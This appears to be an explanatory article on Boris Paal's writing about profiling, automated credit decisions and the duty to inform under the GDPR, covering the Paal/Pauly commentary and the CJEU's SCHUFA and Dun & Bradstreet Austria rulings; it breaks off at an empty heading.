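# Boris Paal on profiling, automated decisions and the duty to inform under the GDPR

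## The Paal/Pauly commentary and the rules it explains

Boris P. Paal (born 1974) is a German law professor at the Technical University of Munich who writes on data protection, media and competition law. He and Daniel Pauly edit a commentary on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which German lawyers call "Paal/Pauly". The GDPR is the EU's main law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. The BDSG supplements it in Germany.

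Part of Paal's work concerns software that assesses people, such as a program a bank uses to accept or refuse loan applications. He has written about what a company must tell people about such processing, when a score counts as a decision about someone, and how the GDPR applies to machine learning and big data.

Paal studied law in Tübingen, Konstanz and Oxford. According to TUM's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Boris Paal*, he held chairs in Freiburg from 2009 to 2021 and in Leipzig from 2021 to 2023, and was a judge at the Regional Court of Hamburg from 2020 to 2023. Since October 2023 he has been Professor of Law and Regulation of the Digital Transformation in Munich. He is also of counsel at Baumgartner Baumann, a law firm for data and digital regulation, according to UnternehmerTUM's *Boris Paal*. He wrote *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen zur Stärkung von Wettbewerb und Innovation*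 (2026), a paper on reforming the EU's data and AI rules, for the Munich chamber of commerce.

### What a German commentary is for

A commentary (*Kommentar*) explains a statute one article at a time. It prints the text of each article, then explains it phrase by phrase in short numbered paragraphs, citing judgments, guidance from the authorities and authors who take a different view. Large commentaries have many authors, who each sign their own explanations, and each signed part counts as a separate publication. In the rival commentary by Jürgen Kühling and Benedikt Buchner, for example, Buchner (2024) is the sole author of *Art. 22 DS-GVO*, the 17-page explanation of the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

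Lawyers use these commentaries as reference books. A lawyer advising a bank on its loan software looks up the article, finds the paragraph on the disputed word, and reads which courts have ruled on it and what the author thinks is right. Neiling (2026), in webinar slides on the TU Berlin website, includes this kind of lookup in a step-by-step test for automated decisions. The second step is to settle whether a decision affects a person seriously enough for the rule to apply. Neiling gives typical cases (an official act, a job application, the run-up to a contract, the use of a report from the credit agency SCHUFA) and then refers the user to the data protection authorities' guidelines and to the relevant commentaries and judgments.

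Commentaries do not bind courts, but German judges cite them, either to support a reading or to record a view they reject. A reading that most commentaries share can be decisive in a case on which no higher court has ruled. Their influence is limited for the GDPR because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority over its meaning, and national courts must follow its interpretation. A CJEU ruling can therefore make a commentary on an EU regulation out of date immediately.

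### The editions and their authors

The first edition came out in 2016, after the EU had adopted the GDPR but before it applied, and covered only the GDPR. Germany then rewrote its data protection act, the BDSG, to fit the GDPR, and the second edition (2018) covered both. A third followed in 2021. Paal (2026), in *Schriften- und Vortragsverzeichnis*, his list of writings and lectures, dates the fourth to 2026. The list also shows that the commentary on Articles 12 to 20, the core of the rights that people have against those who use their data, grew from 83 pages in 2016 to 100 in 2018 and 125 in 2021.

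The 2021 edition runs to more than 1,500 pages. Its table of contents, in the volume edited by Paal and Pauly, has an author's name against every provision. For automated decisions, these are the ones that matter:

| Provision | Subject | Author in 2021 | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 GDPR | Definitions, including profiling | Ernst | 42 |
| Articles 12–14 GDPR | Transparency; duties to inform people unasked | Paal and Hennemann | 64 |
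| Article 15 GDPR | Right of access | Paal | 13 |
| Articles 16–20 GDPR | Correction, erasure, restriction, data portability | Paal | 48 |
| Article 22 GDPR | Automated decisions | Martini | 34 |
| Article 23 GDPR | Limits that national law may set to these rights | Paal | 14 |
| § 31 BDSG | Scoring and credit reports | Frenzel | 5 |
| § 37 BDSG | Automated decisions in insurance | Nolden | 4 |

Mario Martini wrote the commentary on Article 22 that readers often associate with Paal's name. German footnotes cite it as "Paal/Pauly/Martini, Art. 22", with the two editors first, so shortening the reference to "Paal/Pauly" leaves out Martini's name. An editor is responsible for the book as a whole, but editing it does not mean adopting every opinion in it.

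Paal gives his own view of Article 22 in his articles. He lists two from 2023 on credit scoring before the CJEU (one in German, one in English), one from 2024 with Jakob Hüger on the right to a human decision under the EU's 2024 AI Act, and one from 2025 with Lucas Schulz on Article 22 after the court's SCHUFA judgment. Paal and H.-H. Schild also assessed that judgment from the standpoints of the referring court and of academia, in a 2024 piece that appears in a University of Kassel publication list.

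In 2016 Paal alone wrote the commentary on the duties to inform in Articles 12 to 14. Moritz Hennemann, now a professor in Freiburg, joined him for the second and third editions and appears to have taken over in the fourth. Hennemann (2026), in *Publications*, marks his text on these articles in the second and third editions as written "with Boris P. Paal", but names no co-author for the 80 pages on them in the fourth, which he dates to 2025. An earlier list, Hennemann (2025), in *Publikationsverzeichnis*, has the same entry for the fourth edition, which was then forthcoming.

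It is less clear who wrote on Articles 15 and 22 in the fourth edition. Paal's list of March 2026 names him as the book's co-editor, but the list of his own commentaries in Paal/Pauly stops at the third edition. Paal may well have kept Article 15 and Martini Article 22, since authors usually carry their parts forward, but neither scholar's list shows whether they did. The edition also matters when citing a passage on the duties to inform. A passage from 2018 or 2021 is evidence of what Paal and Hennemann thought together, but the same passage in the fourth edition is evidence only of Hennemann's view, even if the wording is unchanged.

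### A refused loan

Suppose Anna applies for a loan of 10,000 euros on a bank's website and enters her income, rent and employer. The bank's software adds its data on her past payments and calculates a 91 per cent probability that she will repay. It rejects her because it turns down everyone below 95 per cent. The website shows the refusal a minute later, and nobody at the bank has looked at her application.

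Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data, and Anna is the data subject because the data are about her. The software profiles her before it refuses her. Article 4(4) defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data that uses the data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the method is, so a points table from the 1970s, run on a computer, meets it just as a neural network does.

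The profiling here produces a number, so it is also scoring. The GDPR does not define scoring, but § 31 BDSG defines it as using a score, meaning a probability value for a person's future behaviour, to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The version Frenzel comments on in 2021 allows this only under certain conditions. The data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The score must not rest on addresses alone, and if the calculation uses Anna's address at all, someone must tell her beforehand and document it.

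The GDPR treats profiling and automated decisions differently. If the bank used Anna's score only to choose which brochure to send her, it would need a legal basis for the processing, and she could object under Article 21, but Article 22 would normally not apply. An automated decision can also be made without profiling anyone, as when software rejects every form with an empty field.

#### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

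Article 22(1), which expressly covers profiling, gives a person the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is based solely on automated processing if no human has a real part in it.

Anna's case has all three elements. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the third. Most arguments start with the second. If a clerk had studied the file and could have granted the loan in spite of the score, the decision would not have been solely automated. If the clerk merely clicks "confirm" on whatever the screen shows, it still is. In the guidelines Neiling refers to, the European data protection authorities ask for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The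 first element becomes difficult when the score comes from an outside agency and the bank merely follows it, as in the SCHUFA case.

The CJEU reads this paragraph as a ban that applies by itself, so the bank needs an exception whether or not Anna complains. Scholars argued for years about whether it was such a ban or a claim that a person has to raise, as the word "right" suggests.

Article 22(2) contains the exceptions, of which there are three.

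- **Contract.** The bank may decide automatically if this is necessary for concluding or performing a contract with Anna. The hard word is "necessary". Automation is obviously cheaper for the bank, but the authorities' guidelines deny necessity where an equally effective and less intrusive way exists. A lender with a flood of small online applications is in a better position here than one that handles a dozen a week.
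- **Law.** EU or national law may authorise the decision if that law also protects the person's rights and interests. § 37 BDSG is the German example, and it concerns insurance. An insurer may, for instance, let software settle a claim when the software grants the customer's request. Anna's bank gains nothing from it.
- **Consent.** Anna may explicitly agree to an automated decision. Her consent has to be free and she can withdraw it at any time, which makes it shaky ground if the bank offers no other way to apply.

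When the bank relies on the exception for contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to take suitable measures to protect Anna. At a minimum, she can give her point of view, contest the decision, and demand that a person at the bank step in. If the software counted a debt she paid off two years ago, she can point this out, and an employee must then take a fresh and serious look at her case, though the bank may still refuse the loan. When the exception comes from a statute, the statute itself must provide the safeguards.

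Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. If a decision rests on such data, none of the three exceptions is enough by itself. The bank would also need suitable safeguards and either Anna's explicit consent to the use of the data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A lender can use sensitive data without realising it, because software that reads account statements will also process payments to a clinic or a political party. The exception for decisions "necessary for the contract" does not by itself cover a refusal based on those payments.

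#### What the bank has to tell her

Anna can use none of this unless she knows that the decision was automated. Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) address this in almost identical words. Each requires the controller to disclose any automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22 and, at least in those cases, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and intended consequences of the processing for the person.

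Articles 13, 14 and 15 differ in when the bank must inform Anna and whether she has to ask. Article 13 covers data that the bank collects from Anna herself, so the information is due when she fills in the form. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as her payment history from a credit agency. The bank must then inform her within a reasonable period, at most a month, or less if it uses the data to write to her or passes them on sooner. Both duties apply without any request. Under Article 15, the right of access, Anna can ask for information at any time, normally free of charge. The bank has a month to answer, which it can extend by two more in complicated cases. Article 12 requires the information under all three articles to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Breaches of any of these articles, or of Article 22, fall in the GDPR's higher band of fines, up to 20 million euros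 or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The timing matters in practice because when Anna fills in the form, the bank has not yet made a decision and can only describe how its software works in general. By the time she asks under Article 15 after the refusal, the bank has made a decision about her. The main dispute over these provisions is whether she can then demand the reasons for that particular decision.

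The right of access may also become narrower. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) reported in March that the European Commission has proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to let controllers reject a request as abusive if the person makes it for purposes other than data protection, such as driving up a severance payment after a dismissal. The proposal would hardly apply to a borrower who wants to know why a computer turned her down.

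## What people must be told about automated processing

When a bank uses software to refuse Anna a loan, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Paal thinks that if the software is self-learning, the bank must describe in general terms how its technology works, but Anna has no right to a reasoned explanation of her own refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave people in her position that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Paal's reading is based on a real difficulty, though, because a company may not know why a self-learning system reached a particular result.

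### The duty step by step

Collecting personal data is enough to trigger the basic duty to inform. Under Article 13, the bank must tell Anna who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses her data, who receives it, how long it is kept and what rights she has. If the bank gets the data from someone other than Anna, Article 14 also requires it to tell her what kinds of data it has and where the data came from.

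Automated decisions must also come with an explanation of their logic and consequences. The bank might write on its form that the software uses income, rent and past payments to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and that it refuses everyone whose estimate is below a threshold, so missed payments can lead to a refusal.

Articles 13 to 15 require companies to explain the logic involved "at least" for automated decisions under Article 22, so it is unclear whether a company that only profiles people must explain its logic too. The data protection authorities call doing so good practice in their guidelines. Companies therefore have a reason to deny that they make automated decisions. *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), an order of Austria's Federal Administrative Court, concerns a credit agency that denied it. The agency argued that its score at most affected which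 payment methods a seller would offer the man who complained, that this did him no serious harm, and that it no longer held a score for him.

Since the form comes before any decision, only a request under Article 15 after the refusal can produce the reasons for it.

Article 12 requires concise and plain text, and Recital 58 suggests adding pictures where they help. A complete account of a scoring system would usually not be concise or plain enough, but Anna may learn nothing useful from a very short one. A bank can reduce this problem by putting the main points on the form and linking to the details.

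The exceptions depend on which article applies. Article 13 has only one, for information the person already has. Article 14(5) repeats it and adds three more:

- informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort;
- EU or national law expressly requires the company to obtain or disclose the data, and protects the person's interests;
- the data must stay confidential under a duty of professional secrecy.

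None of these exceptions applies to a request under Article 15. The company can refuse such a request if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the copy of the data it hands over must not harm the rights of others. National law can restrict all these duties within the limits of Article 23.

Hoeren and Niehoff of the University of Münster cite Paal's commentary twice in their article *KI und Datenschutz*. They were probably using the first edition, which he wrote without Hennemann, because they name Paal alone and published in early 2018. On Article 15, they cite him for the idea that access helps people enforce their rights effectively. On Article 13, they list him as a supporter of the prevailing view that a company must disclose the principle behind a decision but not the formula. The two points are only partly compatible, because knowing the principle isn't always enough to enforce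 one's rights. An applicant who knows that a company has a rule against people with unpaid debts can object to the rule, but the rule alone doesn't tell her that the software has counted a debt she paid off.

### The scoring formula as a trade secret

The distinction between principle and formula is older than the GDPR. On 28 January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (case VI ZR 156/13) ruled on a woman's claim against SCHUFA for the formula behind her score. Applying § 34 of the old BDSG, the court held that she was entitled to know which of her data had gone into the score, but that SCHUFA could keep the formula secret, including the statistical values, the weight of each element and the comparison groups. Hoeren and Niehoff quote the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg making the same point, that "nachvollziehbar" (possible to follow) does not mean "nachrechenbar" (possible to recalculate).

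Paal published a note on the judgment in the law journal *JuristenZeitung* the same year. Hoeren and Niehoff cite page 1006 of the note for the court's main reason, which was that SCHUFA's interest in secrecy outweighed the woman's interest in transparency. The citation shows how Paal reported this reasoning but not whether he agreed with it.

Most German authors then carried the result over to the GDPR. They relied on recital 63, under which access should not adversely affect trade secrets or the copyright in software. They also compared the French and Dutch versions of the recital, which refer to the logic that *underlies* the processing. That wording sounds more like a principle than a calculation.

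The next sentence of recital 63 supports disclosure, since protecting secrets must not lead to a refusal of all information. Hoeren and Niehoff conclude that someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and that a company may sometimes have to hand over the algorithm. They doubt that this would do much damage, because a competitor would still need the source code to turn the algorithm into working software. That seems too optimistic for credit scoring, because the weights are much of what a credit agency sells, and a competent programmer could rebuild a points table from them in an afternoon.

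A reform report published by vzbv (2019), the federation of German consumer organisations, took a middle position. It called for clarification that information on the logic of a decision must include the criteria and their weighting. Where disclosure conflicted with secrecy, it proposed that companies give as much information as they could without revealing their trade secrets. The first proposal would have required disclosure of some of the information that the Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to withhold.

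### Paal on self-learning systems

The owner of a points table can choose whether to disclose its formula, but the owner of a neural network may have nothing comparable to disclose. Paal discussed this problem in a talk in Freiburg in June 2020, which became a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* in 2022.

Paal argues in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law* that self-learning systems make every part of the duty to inform harder to fulfil. A company often cannot state in advance what an analysis is for, or what it will mean for a particular person. Complicated analyses are hard to explain in the plain language that Article 12 requires. A neural network calculates in "hidden layers" between input and output, where it can be difficult or impossible to trace how a result came about. This black-box problem also affects consent,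 because people can validly consent only to something they understand.

Because of these difficulties, Paal argues that for automated decisions the controller should only have to provide general information on how the specific AI technology works. He writes that a right to a substantiated explanation "should be rejected".

The argument that people have no right to an explanation because automated decisions are hard to explain is open to challenge. If a bank cannot explain its system's refusals, one could just as well conclude that it must not let the system make them. Paal expects companies that analyse huge amounts of data to work in a way that lets them inform people adequately about the nature and origin of the data. He does not explain why he does not expect the same for decisions.

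Hoeren and Niehoff had started from the same black box two years earlier and ended up elsewhere. They thought the old dispute about formulas had to begin afresh for AI, and went through what a company could disclose instead. The original algorithm is little use, since learning may have changed its weights and criteria beyond recognition. Information about the training data doesn't reveal what happens in the hidden layers either. They saw more promise in methods that explain one result at a time:

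- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** runs a network's decision backwards and marks which parts of the input counted. For a photo that a program has recognised as a dog, the method might highlight the snout. They were unsure how well it would work beyond images.
- **LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) looks only at the surroundings of a single decision and picks out the features that mattered there. For a failed credit check these might be "unemployed", "debts" and "SCHUFA entry".

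A person can check such a list and object to it. The list is an approximation, and the method may have missed something irrelevant or discriminatory that the network also relied on, so they want companies to disclose this uncertainty too. They consider a good approximation sufficient if it comes with that warning. They think Anna needs to know how the software came to refuse her, which she can learn without knowing how a neural network works.

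#### Data that an analysis creates

Paal also considers personal data that is created by analysis. If a firm combines anonymous purchase records with other files and finds that a particular customer is probably pregnant, the analysis has produced personal data, so he treats the analysis as the moment of collection. Because an original source is hard or impossible to name, he would let the firm give general information, such as where the data stock came from or which systems processed it, together with the means of collection.

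Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception to the duty to inform when informing people would take disproportionate effort. Companies must weigh that effort against the person's interest in being informed, case by case, and Paal says the outcome depends on how deeply the analysis affects fundamental rights and how serious the risks are. A firm that studies shopping trends in millions of old records could often rely on the exception, but a credit agency whose scores cause people to lose contracts rarely could. Even a firm that qualifies must protect people in other ways, for instance by publishing the information.

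For this weighing, Paal wants transparency to cover the technical design and the company's decision-making system as well as the data processing itself. This demanding standard is in some tension with his view that people are owed only general information. He leaves open whether the company must disclose this to the person or only to an authority. He also sees value in certification under Article 42, where an expert body examines the processing and the public sees a seal.

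### The dispute over a right to explanation

Paal's chapter appeared during an international debate over whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation, and he cites both sides in a footnote. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *AI Magazine* in 2017 that it would in effect create one. In their view, a person could ask why an algorithm made a decision, and an adequate answer would at least have to show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for example which features of a loan applicant affect it most.

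Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the same year that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single decision, and found only the general kind in the binding text. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding by themselves, and the binding Article 22(3) does not list explanation among its safeguards. The European Parliament had wanted it included, so the omission looked deliberate. Wachter and her colleagues added that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which require the information to be given before any decision exists.

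Paal reaches the same conclusion as Wachter and her colleagues, but for a different reason. They argue from the text of the GDPR, and their argument would apply to a 1970s points table as much as to a neural network. Paal argues from what companies can realistically explain, so his reason for refusing an explanation does not apply when a system is easy to explain. His short passage on the question does not discuss recital 71.

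### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled the dispute concerned a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a woman the court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (then called Bisnode) had rated her as not creditworthy.

CK asked for the logic involved. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied information showing that she had very good credit, which obviously did not fit the refusal. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, but the agency claimed trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, which still provided no further information. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided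 that CK already knew enough.

She went to the city's administrative court. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) asked a university expert what the agency would have to disclose for her to follow and contest the result. The expert's list was long:

- the data about her that went into the score;
- a mathematical formula that yields her actual score when someone inserts the numbers;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor, such as date of birth, address or sex;
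- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, so that she could see at what age, say, the value changes.

To check that all this was true, the expert also wanted the scores of at least 100 other people, calculated by the same rule at around the same time. The agency would have to document all of these scores, or at least 25 that the court chose. The Vienna court saw that this would expose these people's data and referred the case to the CJEU.

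On the reading in Paal's commentary, CK would have received much less, only the principle behind the score and not the formula. From the kind of general information he describes in his chapter, she might have learned that the agency combines socio-demographic data into a score, that the score predicts whether someone will pay, and that operators may refuse people with a poor one. She could also have asked for the data themselves, which Article 15 grants separately, but she would not have learned why her own score was too low. The agency's sentence about equal weighting comes close to this level of detail, though nothing in Paal's work excuses giving someone false information. Paal also might not have applied his limit here, since he proposed it for processes that may be inexplicable, and the expert thought a simple formula could reproduce CK's score.

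The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the information, which is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). Nobody can sensibly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore used recital 71 to interpret the binding text, whereas Wachter and her colleagues had stressed that the recital was not binding.

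The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The court expressly held that complicated operations do not relieve a company of its duty to explain. This directly contradicts Paal, who had concluded that the duty is limited because the processes can be so complex.

Yet CK does not get the expert's list itself. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The CJEU suggests that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency could say, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations, called counterfactuals, in 2017. They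 suit black boxes well because a company can keep the version of the model that made the decision, change one input at a time and watch the result, without understanding the hidden layers.

The agency had shown CK a good score, but she lost the contract because of a bad one. If the agency withheld the profile it actually sent to the operator, she can demand it under her right of access. The agency must also explain how it arrived at that result and why it differs from the one it showed her. The judges noted in passing that Article 14 covers personal data that a controller generates itself. Paal's chapter also places such data under Article 14, but general information about their source would not explain why CK's two scores differed.

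Paal's chapter predates the judgment and so does not address it. His later work on automated decisions includes the 2025 article with Lucas Schulz on Article 22 after the SCHUFA judgment. The fourth edition of Paal/Pauly does not show whether he has changed his mind about Articles 12 to 14, because he lists Hennemann as the sole author of its commentary on them.

#### Who decides what stays secret

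The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had warned that companies routinely answer requests about the logic of their automated processing by citing trade secrets and little else. Austrian law made this easy because a provision of its data protection act generally ruled out access when it would endanger a business or trade secret.

The CJEU found that EU law precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a case-by-case weighing of interests. It also found that a company must give information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which, rather than the company, weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the comparison scores the Vienna expert had wanted.

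CK has no automatic claim to the formula, so in practice SCHUFA may well keep its own formula secret. But the CJEU's reason is that a formula explains too little to a layperson, whereas the German court in 2014 wanted to protect the formula's owner. A German court can no longer treat weights and comparison groups as secret in every case.

The other Austrian credit agency, whose case the Bundesverwaltungsgericht suspended in 2024 to wait for the CJEU, shows how much this may change. It had told the man that his rating was 2.02, that income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most, and that it assumed a higher risk of default for young people. It called the detailed calculation a trade secret. This explanation would probably have satisfied Paal, and most companies say less. If the score did amount to an automated decision, the agency must now explain how the man's own data led to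 2.02, and give the authority or the court whatever it wants to keep secret.

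## When a score or prediction counts as an automated decision

Anna has a right to an explanation only if someone made an automated decision about her. This is easy to establish if the bank's own software refuses her, but harder if an outside credit agency calculates the score and a bank employee then turns her down. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number, and the bank can argue that a person decided. The CJEU ruled on this situation in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

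Paal wrote about the question both before and after the ruling. Besides his articles on the SCHUFA case and the AI Act, his list of writings includes a 2020 essay on scoring under the GDPR and the BDSG and a 2024 article on SCHUFA scoring and damages. The list gives only titles, dates and co-authors, so it doesn't show what positions he took. The commentary's table of contents likewise lists Martini for Article 22 but doesn't give his reading of it. Paal did, however, reject a right to a reasoned explanation in the 2022 chapter on self-learning systems, and that view bears on the SCHUFA case.

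### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA holds data on 68 million people, according to NYU's *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring*. Banks, landlords, phone companies, utilities and sometimes employers look at its scores. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

In the case behind the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, which Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives as 85.96 per cent, and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided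 whether to sign contracts.

OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020 because nothing showed that SCHUFA had broken § 31 BDSG, the German rule on scoring. OQ then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred two questions to the CJEU on 1 October 2021:

1. Is the automated calculation of a credit score already a decision under Article 22(1), if the agency passes the score to another company and that company draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract?
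2. If not, does the GDPR prevent Germany from setting extra conditions for scoring, as § 31 BDSG does?

SCHUFA argued that the questions were inadmissible because courts may only check whether a data protection authority has dealt with a complaint properly, and because it had informed OQ sufficiently and erased the score. The CJEU rejected both arguments and held that courts must review an authority's decisions on complaints in full.

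#### The Advocate General's opinion

On 16 March 2023, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe delivered an opinion that doesn't bind the judges. According to the CJEU's press release, *Schlussanträge des Generalanwalts in der Rechtssache C-634/21* (2023), he considered Article 22 applicable if the recipient's consistent practice is to base its decisions decisively on the score.

Pikamäe also argued that the agency would then have to explain in sufficient detail how it calculates the score and why it reached a particular result, as part of the "meaningful information about the logic involved". He thought it should name the factors it considers and their weights at an aggregate level. This went well beyond the general information about the technology that Paal had considered sufficient for self-learning systems a year earlier. The judges left the point open in the SCHUFA case and settled it in *Dun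 & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

### How the court applied the three tests

Article 22(1) applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU found that the score met each of these conditions.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the CJEU concluded that the term is wide enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The court reasoned that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". This reading is broader than the one in Buchner (2020), *Mensch versus Maschine*, which predates the ruling. Citing two commentaries, Buchner separated the decision from the automated processing that prepares it. On that distinction, a score would naturally count as preparation and the bank's refusal as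 the decision.

The Court of Justice spent only one paragraph on whether the score rested solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the calculation as automated in its question. The Court of Justice looked at SCHUFA's calculation, not the bank's procedure, so a bank employee who reads the score afterwards cannot make it any less automated.

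Buchner had understood the limits of Article 22 differently. He adopted a classification by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the government. The commission calls a decision algorithm-determined if an algorithm alone makes it, algorithm-driven if a person decides but the software's output restricts the choice, and algorithm-based if the person merely uses the output as information. Buchner thought Article 22 covered only algorithm-determined decisions, but he agreed with the commission that the others could affect people almost as strongly and would need regulation in the long run. The CJEU has since brought some algorithm-driven decisions within reach of Article 22 by treating the score as a decision in itself.

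The bank's behaviour matters for the remaining condition, a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU inferred that the score itself significantly affects the applicant. Genicot notes that the CJEU seems to have swapped two of the tests, because whether the score determines the outcome is a question about who decides. The swap made no difference to OQ, but it shows how much the result depends on a finding of fact about German banks. An agency whose customers behave differently could contest that finding.

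The court also had a practical reason for its reading. If only the bank made a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic involved to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, since it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. This is a strong argument, and it applies however sophisticated the scoring method is.

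### An example with three banks

In an invented example, three banks buy scores from the same agency and treat anything below 90 per cent as low. Each receives 200 applications from people with low scores, and an employee looks at every one.

| Bank | What employees do with a low score | Refusals out of 200 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | Read the score and may overrule it | 196 | 98% |
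| Middle Bank | Ask for payslips in doubtful cases | 150 | 75% |
| South Bank | Always check payslips and existing debts | 100 | 50% |

The agency has very probably made automated decisions about North Bank's applicants. Its computer produced the scores, and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The four applicants whom employees accepted despite low scores hardly change that. The agency therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) and must explain the scores to applicants who ask. North Bank may also have made automated decisions if its employees have no real part in the refusals.

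South Bank's applicants probably cannot rely on Article 22 against the agency, although the agency carried out the same calculation for them. The judgment is unclear about Middle Bank. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, an analysis for the think tank cep, criticises the court for leaving open where strong influence begins and how anyone would prove it in a lawsuit.

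The refusal rate is only indirect evidence. Careful employees might study every file and still refuse 196 people, because many people with low scores have heavy debts. A court would have to establish whether the employees relied on the score or reached the same result independently. The time they spent on each file and the documents they asked for would be better evidence than the refusal rate.

### Objections to the ruling

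The example also shows the most serious weakness of the court's test, which is that whether the agency breaks the law depends on what its customers do with the score. Hoffmann finds it odd that a score should fall under the ban precisely because customers consider it good enough to rely on completely. Genicot adds that the agency has to inform people about automated decisions under Articles 13 and 14 before it knows how a landlord, an employer or a bank will use their scores. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. Under that act, people can obtain their score and the key factors that lowered it, regardless of how anyone later uses the score.

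Genicot's solution would be easier to apply, but it would stretch Article 22 further, because the article requires a significant effect and a score that nobody uses has no such effect on anyone. The court's test fits the text better, though it leaves agencies with uncertainty they can only partly control.

Agencies can reduce the uncertainty through their contracts. Hoffmann expects them to forbid their customers to use the score as the only or decisive basis for a decision. She expects those customers to collect other evidence, such as proof of income. Collecting this evidence takes time, and she reports that some data protection experts called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory for consumers, who had found quick approvals convenient. But someone with a bad score gets a chance to prove her creditworthiness in another way before the bank refuses her.

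Hoffmann quotes SCHUFA's statement that most customers could continue as they did before the judgment, since the scores are important but usually not the only deciding factor. This does not really address the judgment, because a bank can draw strongly on a score without using it alone.

Hoffmann thinks the reasoning also applies beyond credit to other kinds of profiling, such as predictions of work performance or health, and possibly to recommendations that AI systems prepare for human decision-makers. In *Automated Decision-Making and Algorithmic Management*, Martinović (2025) applies the ruling to employment law and reports that many praised it as a landmark, while others said it created "systemic fissures" in the GDPR.

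### Whether the court banned the SCHUFA score

In 2024 the journal *Privacy in Germany* printed a debate between Paal and Schild, "Schild ./. Paal". According to Paal's list, they debated whether the CJEU had declared the SCHUFA score unlawful.

Under the judgment, a score on which others draw strongly is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies. SCHUFA would have difficulty relying on the contract exception because it has no contract with the applicant, though the GDPR mentions a contract with "a data controller", and the bank is also a controller. Explicit consent is possible, but an applicant can refuse or withdraw it. The remaining exception is a national law that authorises the decision, and the Wiesbaden court thought only § 31 BDSG could be such a law.

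The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about § 31. It regulates the *use* of a score, whereas the agency needs permission to *create* one. The Advocate General also considered § 31 contrary to EU law, according to datenrecht.ch. The CJEU left the decision to the Wiesbaden court but set strict conditions. A national law must contain suitable safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. It must also respect the GDPR's general rules in Articles 5 and 6, and it may not fix in advance whose interests prevail. If § 31 failed these tests, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically breach the ban. The Wiesbaden court had not yet decided in February 2024, according to slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024).

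#### The draft § 37a

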